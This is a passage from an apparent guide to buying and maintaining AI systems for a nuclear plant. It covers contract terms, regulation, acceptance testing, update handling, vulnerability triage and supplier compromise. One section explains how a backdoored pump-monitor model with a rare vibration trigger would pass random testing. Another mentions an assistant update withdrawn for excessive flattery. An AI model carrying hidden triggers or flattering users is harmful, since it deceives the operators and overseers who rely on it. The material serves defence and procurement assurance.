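An annex to the publication contains sample contract terms. For risky purchases, the main text suggests listing the allowed and forbidden data flows in the contract. It also suggests putting security requirements in an annex to a long-term contract, so that the parties can update them as attackers improve. This suits AI well because attacks on models change faster than equipment such as pumps does.

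### Demands about the AI itself

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 adds demands that ordinary procurement terms tend to leave out. Operators should ask vendors to:

- disclose what AI a product contains, how it is built in and where the models run
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- accept limits on the use of plant data, covering its location, transmission routes, encryption and storage
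- supply a product that works on site, or at least without permanent access to the internet or the vendor's cloud
- let the operator switch AI features off and on under agreed conditions.

The duty to report bad advice covers failures that a promise to report only vulnerabilities may not. If the pump monitor misses one kind of bearing wear, its software may contain no flaw in the usual sense, and the vendor could stay silent without breaking that promise.

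The contract needs to define "AI" and "switched off". A vendor may describe a trained model as "advanced analytics" and leave it out of the disclosure, so the definition of AI could cover any component that learned its behaviour from data. "Switched off" should mean that the model no longer processes readings or sends anything out, because otherwise the vendor could take the predictions off the screen and leave the model running.

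### When a large vendor refuses to negotiate

A large software company may offer only its standard licence. The plant should read that licence before testing anything, because the IAEA warns that a forbidden security test can void the warranty. It can then look for another way to get what each missing clause would have provided:

| The vendor refuses | Possible substitute | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
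| An audit by the plant | A recent report from an independent auditor | The auditor may not have examined this product |
| Access to source code | The vendor's test results with secrets removed, or a review under a non-disclosure agreement | The plant sees only what the vendor selects |
| Limits on data use | An on-site version with outside connections blocked | Support files may still carry data out |
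| A fixed model version | A local copy that the vendor cannot update | The plant has to fetch security fixes itself |
| An off switch | A way to disconnect the whole product and work without it | The plant also loses the functions that use no AI |

The vendor may also agree to escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it under set conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. For an AI product, the deposit should include the model weights and everything needed to run them.

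Certificates can replace some audits, but the IAEA cautions that meeting a standard does not make a product secure enough for a particular use. Many off-the-shelf products do not get beyond the fourth of the seven assurance levels in Common Criteria, an international scheme.

The IAEA recommends that the buyer's computer security contact review every exception, and that exceptions to network or information protection rules be especially hard to get. Running the document assistant on an isolated server makes up for most contract terms a vendor refuses. A vendor that refuses both an audit and a fixed version is probably the wrong choice for a monitor that trips pumps, however good its model is.

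### What the law requires

The December 2025 guidance is explicitly voluntary, and the IAEA publication is not binding either. A plant can make parts of them binding on a vendor by copying them into the contract. The legal duties were as follows in early December 2026:

| Law or standard | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.54 | US nuclear plant operators | In force; revision proposed in June 2026 |
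| CIP-013 | Operators of important parts of the North American power grid | Version 2 in force; later versions on the way |
| NIS2 Directive | Medium and large EU operators in energy, water, health, chemicals and other sectors | Applies through national laws, due since October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of digital products in the EU | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
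| AI Act | Providers and users of AI in the EU | In force in stages; the date for high-risk systems has been under revision |

#### US nuclear plants

The US nuclear cyber rule (*Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, eCFR, as of 13 July 2026) requires "high assurance" of protection against attacks up to the design basis threat, the strongest adversary a plant must be able to withstand. It covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and any supporting system whose compromise would harm those functions. An advisory monitor on turbine-side pumps may fall outside the rule, but if a monitor is on pumps that cool the reactor, the plant must either protect it or show why its compromise would do no harm.

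The rule requires the plant to evaluate changes to protected equipment before making them. It does not mention AI or place any direct duty on vendors. But if the monitor is protected equipment, new weights count as a change, so the contract has to give the plant enough time and information to assess them. The plant must also keep its supporting records until the regulator terminates its licence, which could be decades away. A vendor's documents are of little use for this if the plant can read them only while it pays for a subscription.

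In June 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed lighter rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, 2026). The public comment period closed on 27 July. The proposal seems to have still been open in late October, because *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule as the first major reactor rule change completed under the same presidential order.

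The proposal would keep the basic duty but cut about 19 percent of the security controls in the accompanying guidance. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) already includes a new draft of that guidance. The proposal would also drop the separate procedure for reporting cyber events, which no plant has used because operators report such events under the general safety and security rules. Applicants for new reactors could choose between 73.54 and 73.110, a newer rule that adjusts protection to the possible consequences. The NRC wrote 73.110 for Part 53, an optional licensing framework that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

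US plants may currently store safeguards information, a legal category of sensitive security details, only on computers without a network connection, so they cannot put it in a shared index. The NRC proposes to let staff view it over a network if the computers that hold it meet a federal security standard. Until the proposal becomes final, the plant has to keep this material out of the document assistant.

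#### The power grid

The US energy regulator FERC approved the first version of CIP-013, the supply chain standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), in *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards* (2018). The standard requires grid operators to have a plan for buying important control systems. The plan must cover, among other things, how vendors report incidents, disclose known vulnerabilities and prove that software is genuine. The standard does not cover the contract terms themselves or whether the vendor complies with them, so an operator can comply by requesting a clause even if the vendor refuses it.

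The first version of CIP-013 became enforceable on 1 October 2020. Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013* points out that the plans required by the standard did not have to cover contracts already in effect, and quotes FERC auditors who noted this in 2023. Since the most important contracts usually run for years, many purchases stayed outside the plans for a long time.

FERC's *Order No. 912* (2025) requires NERC to close gaps in the standards within 18 months of 18 September 2025, or by March 2027. In its summary, FERC instead counts the 18 months from the order's effective date, which is later. In response, NERC has proposed CIP-013-4, according to Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*.

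Version 3 comes before that and adapts the standard to virtual machines. Its final draft is NERC's *CIP-013-3* (2024). FERC approved version 3 with ten related standards in March 2026. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the starting date, although the 24-month rule it describes points to 1 July.

CIP-013 exempts equipment covered by a nuclear plant's 73.54 security plan. The standard is more relevant to the plant's switchyard, and to operators of large gas or hydroelectric plants who buy a similar pump monitor.

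#### The European Union

NIS2 requires operators to manage the security of their direct suppliers, taking account of each supplier's weaknesses and development practices. It applies to electricity from nuclear plants, although governments may treat some nuclear activities as matters of national security. After a significant incident, the operator has 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. NIS2 is a directive, so operators have to check their own country's law. Many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law.

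Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that make digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also design products securely, check the components they buy and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They will also have to compile a software bill of materials but will not have to give it to customers, so the plant still needs a contract clause that entitles it to a copy.

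The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. A monitor that trips pumps could well qualify, while one that only advises on maintenance is a borderline case. Providers of high-risk systems have to document them, control the quality of training data and protect the model against data poisoning. Another drawback of building such a system in-house is that the plant takes on these duties itself.

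These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. A plant should check the consolidated text for the date in force when it signs a contract. It can also write the duties into the contract so that they apply regardless of the legal date.

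### Factory and site acceptance tests

A factory acceptance test takes place before the vendor ships the system, and a site acceptance test after it arrives. Serious weaknesses should come to light at the factory, where the vendor can still redesign the product. Following the IAEA's advice, the factory test of the pump monitor could run like this:

1. The vendor builds the system on a clean machine from a written procedure.
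2. Testers check every security requirement and look for publicly known vulnerabilities.
3. They try to break in, which may damage or alter the system.
4. The vendor rebuilds it from the same procedure, to remove anything the testers left behind.
5. Both sides record the hashes of the weights, programs and settings.
6. The vendor seals the hardware and sends the software by a separate route, so that one thief or courier cannot tamper with both.
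7. The plant accepts a report of passed and failed tests, exemptions, and checks postponed until delivery.

At the plant, different people should repeat some of the tests with different tools. Much of the risk passes to the plant when it accepts the system, and configuration rules make later changes difficult. Some functions, such as alerts to the plant's own security centre, can only be tested after installation. The IAEA therefore recommends closer monitoring during the initial period of use.

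The IAEA estimates that vendor certification under IEC 62443-2-4, a standard for suppliers of industrial systems, could reduce acceptance testing to 60, 40 or 25 percent of the full amount, depending on the grade, but it had no empirical evidence for these figures. The standard concerns the supplier's security practices, so a certificate does not justify shortening the tests of the AI model.

#### What AI adds to the tests

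A model can pass its factory test and fail at the plant because the sensors sit in a different place on the pump. Staff should first replay the factory's test recordings on the installed system. If the outputs differ from those at the factory, something in the software or hardware has changed. If they match but the model does badly on live readings, the sensors or the pumps are the more likely cause.

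The plant's 12 pumps together have only about 1.2 serious bearing faults a year, so live readings hardly test fault detection. The plant can instead replay recorded faults that the vendor has never seen. A technician can also mount a sensor on a vibration calibrator, a device that shakes it by a known amount, and check the whole path from sensor to alert. Another test is to disconnect a sensor and check that the monitor reports missing data rather than a healthy pump.

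CISA and its partners advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Even one false alarm per pump per year would give this plant ten false alarms for every real fault.

Testers should ask the document assistant each question several times, because developers usually build some randomness into a language model's answers. If the assistant gives the wrong torque value one time in five, asking once has an 80 percent chance of missing the problem, while asking ten times has an 11 percent chance. The factory test should use made-up procedures and drawings, since the agencies advise against exposing real plant data in test systems.

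They also recommend testing in simple simulations first, then on realistic equipment, and only then in the working plant. For the pump monitor, the last stage could be six months in which it runs while technicians continue all their manual rounds.

### Commercial-grade dedication

Some nuclear equipment has to come from suppliers with a special quality assurance programme, which few companies maintain. US plants may instead buy an ordinary commercial product and show that it is good enough for a safety function, a process called commercial-grade dedication. It applies only to equipment that performs a safety function, so the advisory pump monitor would not normally need it, but a monitor that trips safety-related pumps could need it.

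The plant or a specialist company identifies the product's critical characteristics, the properties it must have to do its safety job. For a relay, these might include its dimensions, switching voltage and response time. The buyer then verifies them by one or more of four methods: testing and inspecting the item, surveying the supplier's quality controls, watching the product being made, or relying on a documented record of good performance. For digital products, the buyer also examines dependability, including how the supplier develops software and handles errors.

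Each method becomes harder to apply to a learned model:

| Method | Works for a relay because | Difficulty with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and inspection | A few measurements cover its function | No short list of inputs covers every pattern of wear |
| Supplier survey | The factory controls what matters | Other organisations may have supplied the data or a parent model |
| Watching manufacture | An inspector can see a wrong part or step | An inspector cannot see what the model learns |
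| Performance record | The next relay is nearly the same | Retraining produces a different model, and its record starts again |

Buyers also have to test an AI model in more situations, rather than test more copies of it. A buyer can test 20 relays from a batch of 1,000 to find manufacturing defects, but copies of a weights file are identical, so testing more of them adds nothing.

Dedication may still be possible for a small, fixed model. If the model takes three inputs, each within a narrow range, testers might cover nearly all the combinations that matter. They can't do that for a language model or a complex vibration model. A conventional vibration switch is far easier to dedicate, which is another reason to use it for the pump trip.

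The dedication checklist should also include a question about built-in AI, even for an ordinary controller. The rules may also change. Power Magazine reports that a separate NRC proposal from July 2026 includes quality assurance among its 17 measures.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the plant needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

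*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the result is 2,995 tests. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ *p*. The last column shows how long this plant would wait for that many real bearing faults:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure | Waiting time at 1.2 faults a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 24 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 250 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2,500 years |
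| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 25,000 years |

Even 50 such plants together would need 50 years to collect 2,995 faults. Simulating faults is much quicker, but it tests the model on what the simulator's designers think a fault looks like.

The tests must be independent. A failing bearing may produce 43,200 readings in a month, but they all come from one fault, so they count as roughly one test. The tests must also be representative. If all the recordings come from pumps at full speed, they provide little evidence about a pump that is starting up.

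If one test fails, the plant cannot fix the model and still count the earlier successes, because the repaired model is a new one. The plant can decide in advance to permit one failure, but it then needs 4,742 tests. It should not decide this after seeing the failure, because a vendor that is allowed to keep extending the test will eventually pass by luck.

#### Why the calculation does not cover a hidden trigger

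The calculation assumes that the cases in service resemble those in the test, but an attacker with a backdoor chooses the case. Suppose the pump monitor ignores all wear whenever a certain vibration pattern appears, and the pattern occurs naturally once in a billion readings. The chance that 2,995 random tests include it is about 0.0003 percent. The model would pass, and its ordinary failure rate might be below 1 in 1,000, but the monitor would fail every time the attacker sent the pattern.

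Ten times as many tests would hardly change this, so a perfect test result is no reason to remove the separate alarm.

### Five clauses for the pump monitor

These clauses are for the monitor that only advises. The numbers are illustrative, and a lawyer would have to add definitions and remedies.

1. **The vendor lists every trained model in the product and changes none of them without the plant's written consent.** At the factory and again on site, staff search the delivered files for unlisted models and compare the hashes of the weights with the list. They then try to install a version that the plant has not approved. The system must refuse it.

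2. **The vendor uses the plant's readings only to adapt and support this monitor, and deletes them within 30 days of the contract's end.** An independent auditor compares the vendor's training records and storage with the list of files the plant has sent. This is the weakest of the five tests, because an auditor cannot find a copy that the vendor hides.

3. **The monitor works fully for 90 days without any connection to the vendor or the internet.** Staff block all outside connections during the factory test and run the system for a week, then set the clock forward 90 days and run it again. This can reveal a licence check that would otherwise stop the monitor months later.

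4. **Plant staff can switch the model off without the vendor's help, and the raw readings stay visible.** During the site test, an operator switches it off while a technician shakes a sensor with the calibrator. The reading must appear on the screen, the separate fixed-limit alarm must sound, and the model must neither produce a prediction nor send any data.

5. **The monitor misses fewer than 5 percent of serious bearing faults and raises no more than three false alarms a year across the 12 pumps.** The plant collects 59 fault recordings from plants that do not supply the vendor, and the monitor has to catch all of them. Staff also run it on a year of healthy readings that the vendor has not seen.

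The fault test in the fifth clause can easily fail a good monitor. A monitor that misses only 1 percent of faults has a 45 percent chance of missing at least one of the 59 recordings and failing. If the parties agree beforehand on 93 recordings with one miss allowed, the test gives the plant the same confidence, and that monitor's chance of failing drops to 24 percent. The vendor may well accept the work of finding 34 more recordings, particularly if the plant holds back a fifth of the price until the monitor passes.

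## Updates, new vulnerabilities and compromised suppliers

The pump monitor may run for ten years or more after its acceptance test, and much of what the plant tested will change. Programmers will patch its libraries, the vendor will retrain the model on new readings, and another company may buy the vendor. The IAEA assigns such events to the "correct" stage, the last of its four procurement stages. The plant establishes a secure starting point in the preceding "use" stage, then acts in the correct stage when outside events make that starting point inadequate.

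The table applies some of the IAEA's triggers to the example systems:

| Trigger | Example | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a product ends | The monitor's operating system no longer gets security fixes | Pay for extended support, or replace it |
| A supplier merges, changes owner or goes bankrupt | A competitor buys the monitor's vendor | Renegotiate, or move to another supplier |
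| Attackers become more capable | National authorities issue a new threat statement | Hold a joint exercise with the vendor, add protection |
| The law changes | A government bars the assistant's language model | Install a substitute |
| A standard becomes obsolete | Attackers can forge an old type of digital signature | Update the software and sign stored files again |

The IAEA advises buyers to keep contracts flexible enough to allow such corrections without renegotiating or holding a new tender each time.

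### Testing and installing an update

For the pump monitor, an update could go like this:

1. Staff switch off automatic updates and record the exact version of everything that can affect a prediction, including weights, libraries, settings, drivers and firmware.
2. The vendor states what it has changed and why, and the new version goes through the same intake checks as the first one.
3. Staff run a saved set of test cases on the old and new versions and compare the results case by case.
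4. The new version runs beside the old one on live readings for four weeks, but only the test engineer sees its alerts.
5. Staff switch two of the 12 pumps to the new version, and the other ten a few weeks later.
6. They keep the old version complete and practise going back to it.

The third step needs a case-by-case comparison because total scores can conceal a fault that the new version no longer recognises. If each version misses a different one of 93 fault recordings, their scores are identical, even though the new version misses a fault that the old one caught. The vendor does not see the recordings, and staff can add a recording of every new bearing fault at the plant to the set.

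Testing is much quicker if the vendor delivers security fixes separately from new weights. When only a library has changed, the model should produce the same outputs as before, apart from small rounding differences, and staff can check this in an afternoon. If the vendor bundles the fix with a retrained model, every output may change slightly, and the plant has to repeat the full test before it can install an urgent fix. The plant also has to check the origin of the new training data.

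Going back to an old version can fail if the new version has converted the database to a format the old one cannot read, or if updated firmware does not work with an older driver. The old version also still contains any flaw the update fixed, so the plant should run it only for a limited time and with outside connections blocked.

Some tests are worth repeating even without an update. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend periodic testing, especially for models that keep learning in use, because their performance can drift. The pump monitor's weights stay fixed, but it may still make errors when the pumps change, for example after technicians fit a type of bearing it wasn't trained on.

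### Unannounced changes to hosted models

Suppose the plant also gives staff a hosted assistant for general manuals. The provider can change the assistant's weights, hidden instructions, filters or hardware overnight, and the plant has no file whose hash it can check. Some providers offer dated versions that they promise not to alter. This helps, but the filters around a dated version may still change, and providers eventually retire old versions.

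A provider's own tests do not always catch a bad update. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said its pre-release tests had looked good.

The plant can detect many changes by asking the assistant the same questions every day and counting the correct answers. If the assistant normally gets 95 percent right, it will get 17 or fewer out of 20 right about one day in 13 by chance. With 200 questions, an equally large drop, to 170, would practically never happen by chance, so it is reason enough to suspend the assistant and repeat its acceptance test.

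Daily questions can miss a change that affects only a rare topic, and they detect a change only after it has happened. The contract should also require notice, for example 30 days before the provider replaces or retires a version. If the plant cannot tolerate a surprise change even for a day, it should run the model itself.

### Why the number of known vulnerabilities doubled

Researchers and companies publish software flaws as numbered CVE records, and in 2026 they published too many for any plant to read them all. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws.

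VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of these flaws, which would be some 1,400 of the year's records. That share is roughly unchanged, but with twice as many flaws, it would mean twice as many exploited ones. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google as reporting a rise of almost 100 percent in exploitation. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's security unit Talos counted 105 percent more published flaws than a year earlier but only 37 percent more additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws.

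The 1.4 percent is best treated as a rough figure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates the count of published flaws but not of exploited ones. Its list of exploited flaws also uses the date each flaw was listed, which can be much later than the first attack.

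#### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses AI to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of what it finds in open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of it:

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
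| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic's ledger gained almost 800 findings for every fix, which VulnCheck calls a failure. The ledger probably undercounts fixes, however. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

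Many findings are also unconfirmed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring files, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine.

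Finding flaws has become much faster than confirming and repairing them. A plant will more often learn of a flaw in one of its software libraries before a fix exists, and will need a way to protect the system in the meantime. A search that finds no CVE records for a library is also weaker evidence than it used to be that the library has no known flaws, because thousands of findings have not yet been published.

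### A worked triage for the pump monitor

A component list reduces this flood to a manageable number. In the table, only the first figure is real, and the others are assumptions for a monitor with about 180 software components:

| Question | Records left |
|---|---|
| Has someone published the flaw in 2026? | 100,000 |
| Is the affected product on the monitor's component list? | 400 |
| Does the flaw affect the installed version? | 90 |
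| Could an attacker reach the flawed code at this plant? | 12 |
| Do attackers already exploit it, or could it falsify predictions unnoticed? | 2 |

A program can answer the second and third questions. An engineer who spends half an hour on each of the remaining 90 records needs 45 hours, or about an hour a week. Reading all 100,000 at five minutes each would take nearly five people a year of full-time work.

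One of the last two flaws might be in the database connector. Attackers already exploit this flaw elsewhere, and here it would let anyone who controls the plant database run programs on the monitor's server. The other might be in a calculation library, where an unusual reading can distort the result. Nobody has reported an attack that uses it, but it could prevent the monitor from detecting a worn bearing, which is the worst outcome for this system. The plant deals with both flaws within days and can leave the other ten reachable ones until the next planned update. It keeps a record of the 78 unreachable flaws because a new network connection could make some of them reachable.

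Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited deserve higher priority, but the others should stay on the list. Catalogues of exploited flaws cover only detected attacks, mostly on ordinary companies, and an attacker interested in one nuclear plant may choose a flaw that no catalogue lists. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, similarly recommends combining exploitation data with the system's exposure and the harm an attack could do.

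The triage also depends on how complete the component list is. In a test of Python projects by Bhuiyan and colleagues, the best tool omitted a third of the components. If the plant's list had the same gap, about 30 of the 90 relevant records would never appear. CVE records mostly concern code, so news of a backdoor in the monitor's parent model might appear only in a paper or a notice from the university. Somebody at the plant therefore has to watch for the names of the parent model and its datasets as well.

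### Fast patches and slow approval

Security staff want to install a fix within days, while a nuclear plant may take months to approve a change. Microsoft fixed a flaw in supported versions of Windows in March 2017, and on 12 May the WannaCry attack exploited that flaw to disable computers around the world. A plant that needed three months to approve the fix would still have been exposed. But an untested update could itself disable the monitor.

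The IAEA suggests weighing the risk of delaying a patch against the requirements for safety and reliability. A rough calculation shows what matters. Testing is worth the wait if:

*q* × *A* < *r* × *B*

Here *q* is the chance of an attack through the flaw during the wait, and *A* is the harm from that attack. *r* is the amount by which testing lowers the chance of a faulty update, and *B* is the harm from such an update. Suppose two weeks of testing lower the chance of a faulty update from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and an attack would do ten times as much harm as a faulty update. Waiting then makes sense only if the chance of an attack in those two weeks is below 0.18 percent. That is plausible for a server with no outside connection, but much less so for an internet-facing gateway with a flaw that attackers already exploit.

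While staff test a fix, the plant can often cut off access to the flaw by blocking a connection, removing a program, or disconnecting the whole monitor and returning to manual rounds. For the monitor that trips pumps, staff can switch off the trip function and rely on the conventional vibration switch. The IAEA accepts such measures for a short period but warns that they do not stay effective, because attackers improve. Each measure should therefore have an expiry date and a named person who removes or renews it.

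The conflict gets worse as equipment ages. The IAEA notes that makers of ordinary firewalls may support them for about three to five years, while a plant system can run for more than ten. Once support ends, the plant may have to find and repair flaws itself, possibly without the source code, and current scanners may no longer recognise attacks on the old software. Windows XP was out of support when WannaCry struck, and Microsoft released an emergency fix for it only the next day. The IAEA recommends collecting all available patches before support ends and storing them securely. This helps for a while, but it does not protect against flaws that researchers discover later.

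### The first day after a supplier reports a compromise

Suppose the monitor's vendor reports that an intruder has had access to the computers it uses to build its software, probably since 1 March. The plant installed version 3.3.0 in April.

1. **Confirm the warning.** Staff call back on the number in the contract. An attacker could fake such a call to persuade the plant to install an "emergency update".
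2. **Find what is affected.** They search the component lists and the internal store for everything from this vendor, including spares in the warehouse. They also list the vendor's accounts and remote connections, and the plant data it holds.
3. **Isolate it.** They unplug the monitor's server from the network and close the vendor's remote login. They leave the server running, because switching it off would erase traces in its memory.
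4. **Return to manual operation.** The control room learns that it can no longer trust the monitor. A technician measures all 12 pumps with the handheld meter, which takes about three hours at 15 minutes per pump. The fixed-limit alarm stays on.
5. **Preserve evidence.** Specialists copy the server's memory, then its drives and the network logs. They compute hashes of the copies and record who made them and when.
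6. **Notify others.** The plant informs its security centre and the authorities within the legal deadlines, and warns other plants that use the monitor.
7. **Restore from a trusted copy.** Staff rewrite the server's firmware, erase the drives and install version 3.2.0, which they approved in January.

The measurements in the fourth step replace the monitor and also check its earlier results. If someone altered the monitor, it may have failed to report a worn bearing for weeks, so the technician has to check the pumps that it classified as healthy.

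The last step may have to wait. The vendor's estimate that the intruder arrived on 1 March could be wrong, and if the intruder arrived in December, version 3.2.0 is suspect too. The plant can rely on manual rounds until investigators have better evidence for the date. It can also compare how versions 3.2.0 and 3.3.0 respond to the saved fault recordings. If 3.3.0 misses a fault that 3.2.0 detects, that would be a strong warning sign, though the comparison would not reveal a carefully hidden trigger.

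If the intruder may have copied the vendor's signing key, the plant stops accepting signatures made with it. It can still recognise version 3.2.0 by the hash it recorded in January. Before reconnecting the vendor, the plant should ask for evidence that the vendor has replaced every password and key, which Trivy's maintainer failed to do.

If the compromised supplier is the document assistant's vendor and it held plant drawings, staff also have to work out which drawings the intruder could have read and whether the equipment shown in them needs stronger physical protection.

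These steps depend on the vendor notifying the facility. The IAEA warns that suppliers may fail to report an intrusion, or may deliver a compromised item because they did not know about an attack on one of their own suppliers. It also argues that suppliers should not decide which flaws are significant, since they may not know what their products do in the plant. The contract can require the vendor to report every intrusion into its development systems, whether or not it believes customers are affected. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend a response plan specifically for the AI supply chain. Practising the plan with the vendor once a year would show whether the contact details are still correct.

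### When a supplier disappears or changes hands

If a vendor goes bankrupt, the plant can keep using its monitor but nobody will repair it, whereas a hosted model becomes unavailable once the provider withdraws it. If a vendor is sold, the plant may see no change at first, but the new owner may move support to another country, dismiss the engineers who know the product or want to train on customers' data. The plant should repeat its supplier review after a sale, and the contract can let it leave if the supplier fails that review.

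The IAEA also warns that ending a contract can leave a period in which nobody meets the security requirements. If the old vendor's support ends in June and the new vendor's starts in September, the plant has no one to call about a flaw found in July. The contracts should overlap, and the old vendor should lose its accounts and return or destroy plant data when it leaves.

#### The US government's exclusion of Anthropic

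A government can also remove a supplier that is solvent and willing to continue. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises what followed, based on the court's opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February, insisting on contract terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March the department formally declared the use of Claude in its systems a supply chain risk. Three days later it ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

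Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California voided the designation made under one law, ruling that it was retaliation for criticism, and the government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. This ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

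On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

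The majority here relied on a fear that Anthropic might later alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, although the label "supply chain risk" usually suggests sabotage or spying. Whether or not that fear was justified in this case, a supplier that controls updates can change which tasks a model refuses.

The order does not cover a commercial nuclear plant's own operations, though it could matter to a company that also does defence work. Its timetable also shows how little time other customers might have to replace an excluded supplier. The 180 days ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled, so a customer could not safely wait for the outcome. If a government excluded the pump monitor's vendor, the plant might need three months to choose a replacement, two for factory and site tests, and six for a trial alongside manual rounds, a total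 of eleven months and almost twice the time the order allowed.

### What to hold in advance

| Event | Local copy | Exit terms | Tested substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | Keeps the installed version running | An insolvency administrator may not honour them | Needed when a serious flaw appears that nobody will fix |
| Withdrawal of a hosted model | Usually unavailable | Notice gives time to move | Needed on the last day of service |
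| Sale to an unsuitable owner | Lets the plant refuse updates while it decides | Allow the plant to leave and have its data deleted | Strengthens its position in negotiations |
| Government exclusion | No use if the plant has to remove the product | Can settle who pays for the change | Needed by the government's deadline |

A local copy has to include everything the system needs to run: weights, programs, settings, installation instructions, patches and a licence key that works without contacting the vendor. Staff should install the copy once on an empty machine to find any missing files while the vendor still exists and can easily replace them.

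Exit terms should cover the notice period, help with moving to another supplier, the return of data in a usable format and the right to keep using the installed version. They cannot make a bankrupt company delete files, which is another reason to limit the sensitive files sent to suppliers.

The plant's own simple model and the handheld meter, which staff already know, are a modest substitute for the pump monitor. As a substitute for the document assistant, the plant can keep a second open-weight language model in its internal store, test it with the same questions as the first and use it for one week a year. The second model should come from a different developer, and the plant has to check the bill of materials to see which models it was derived from.
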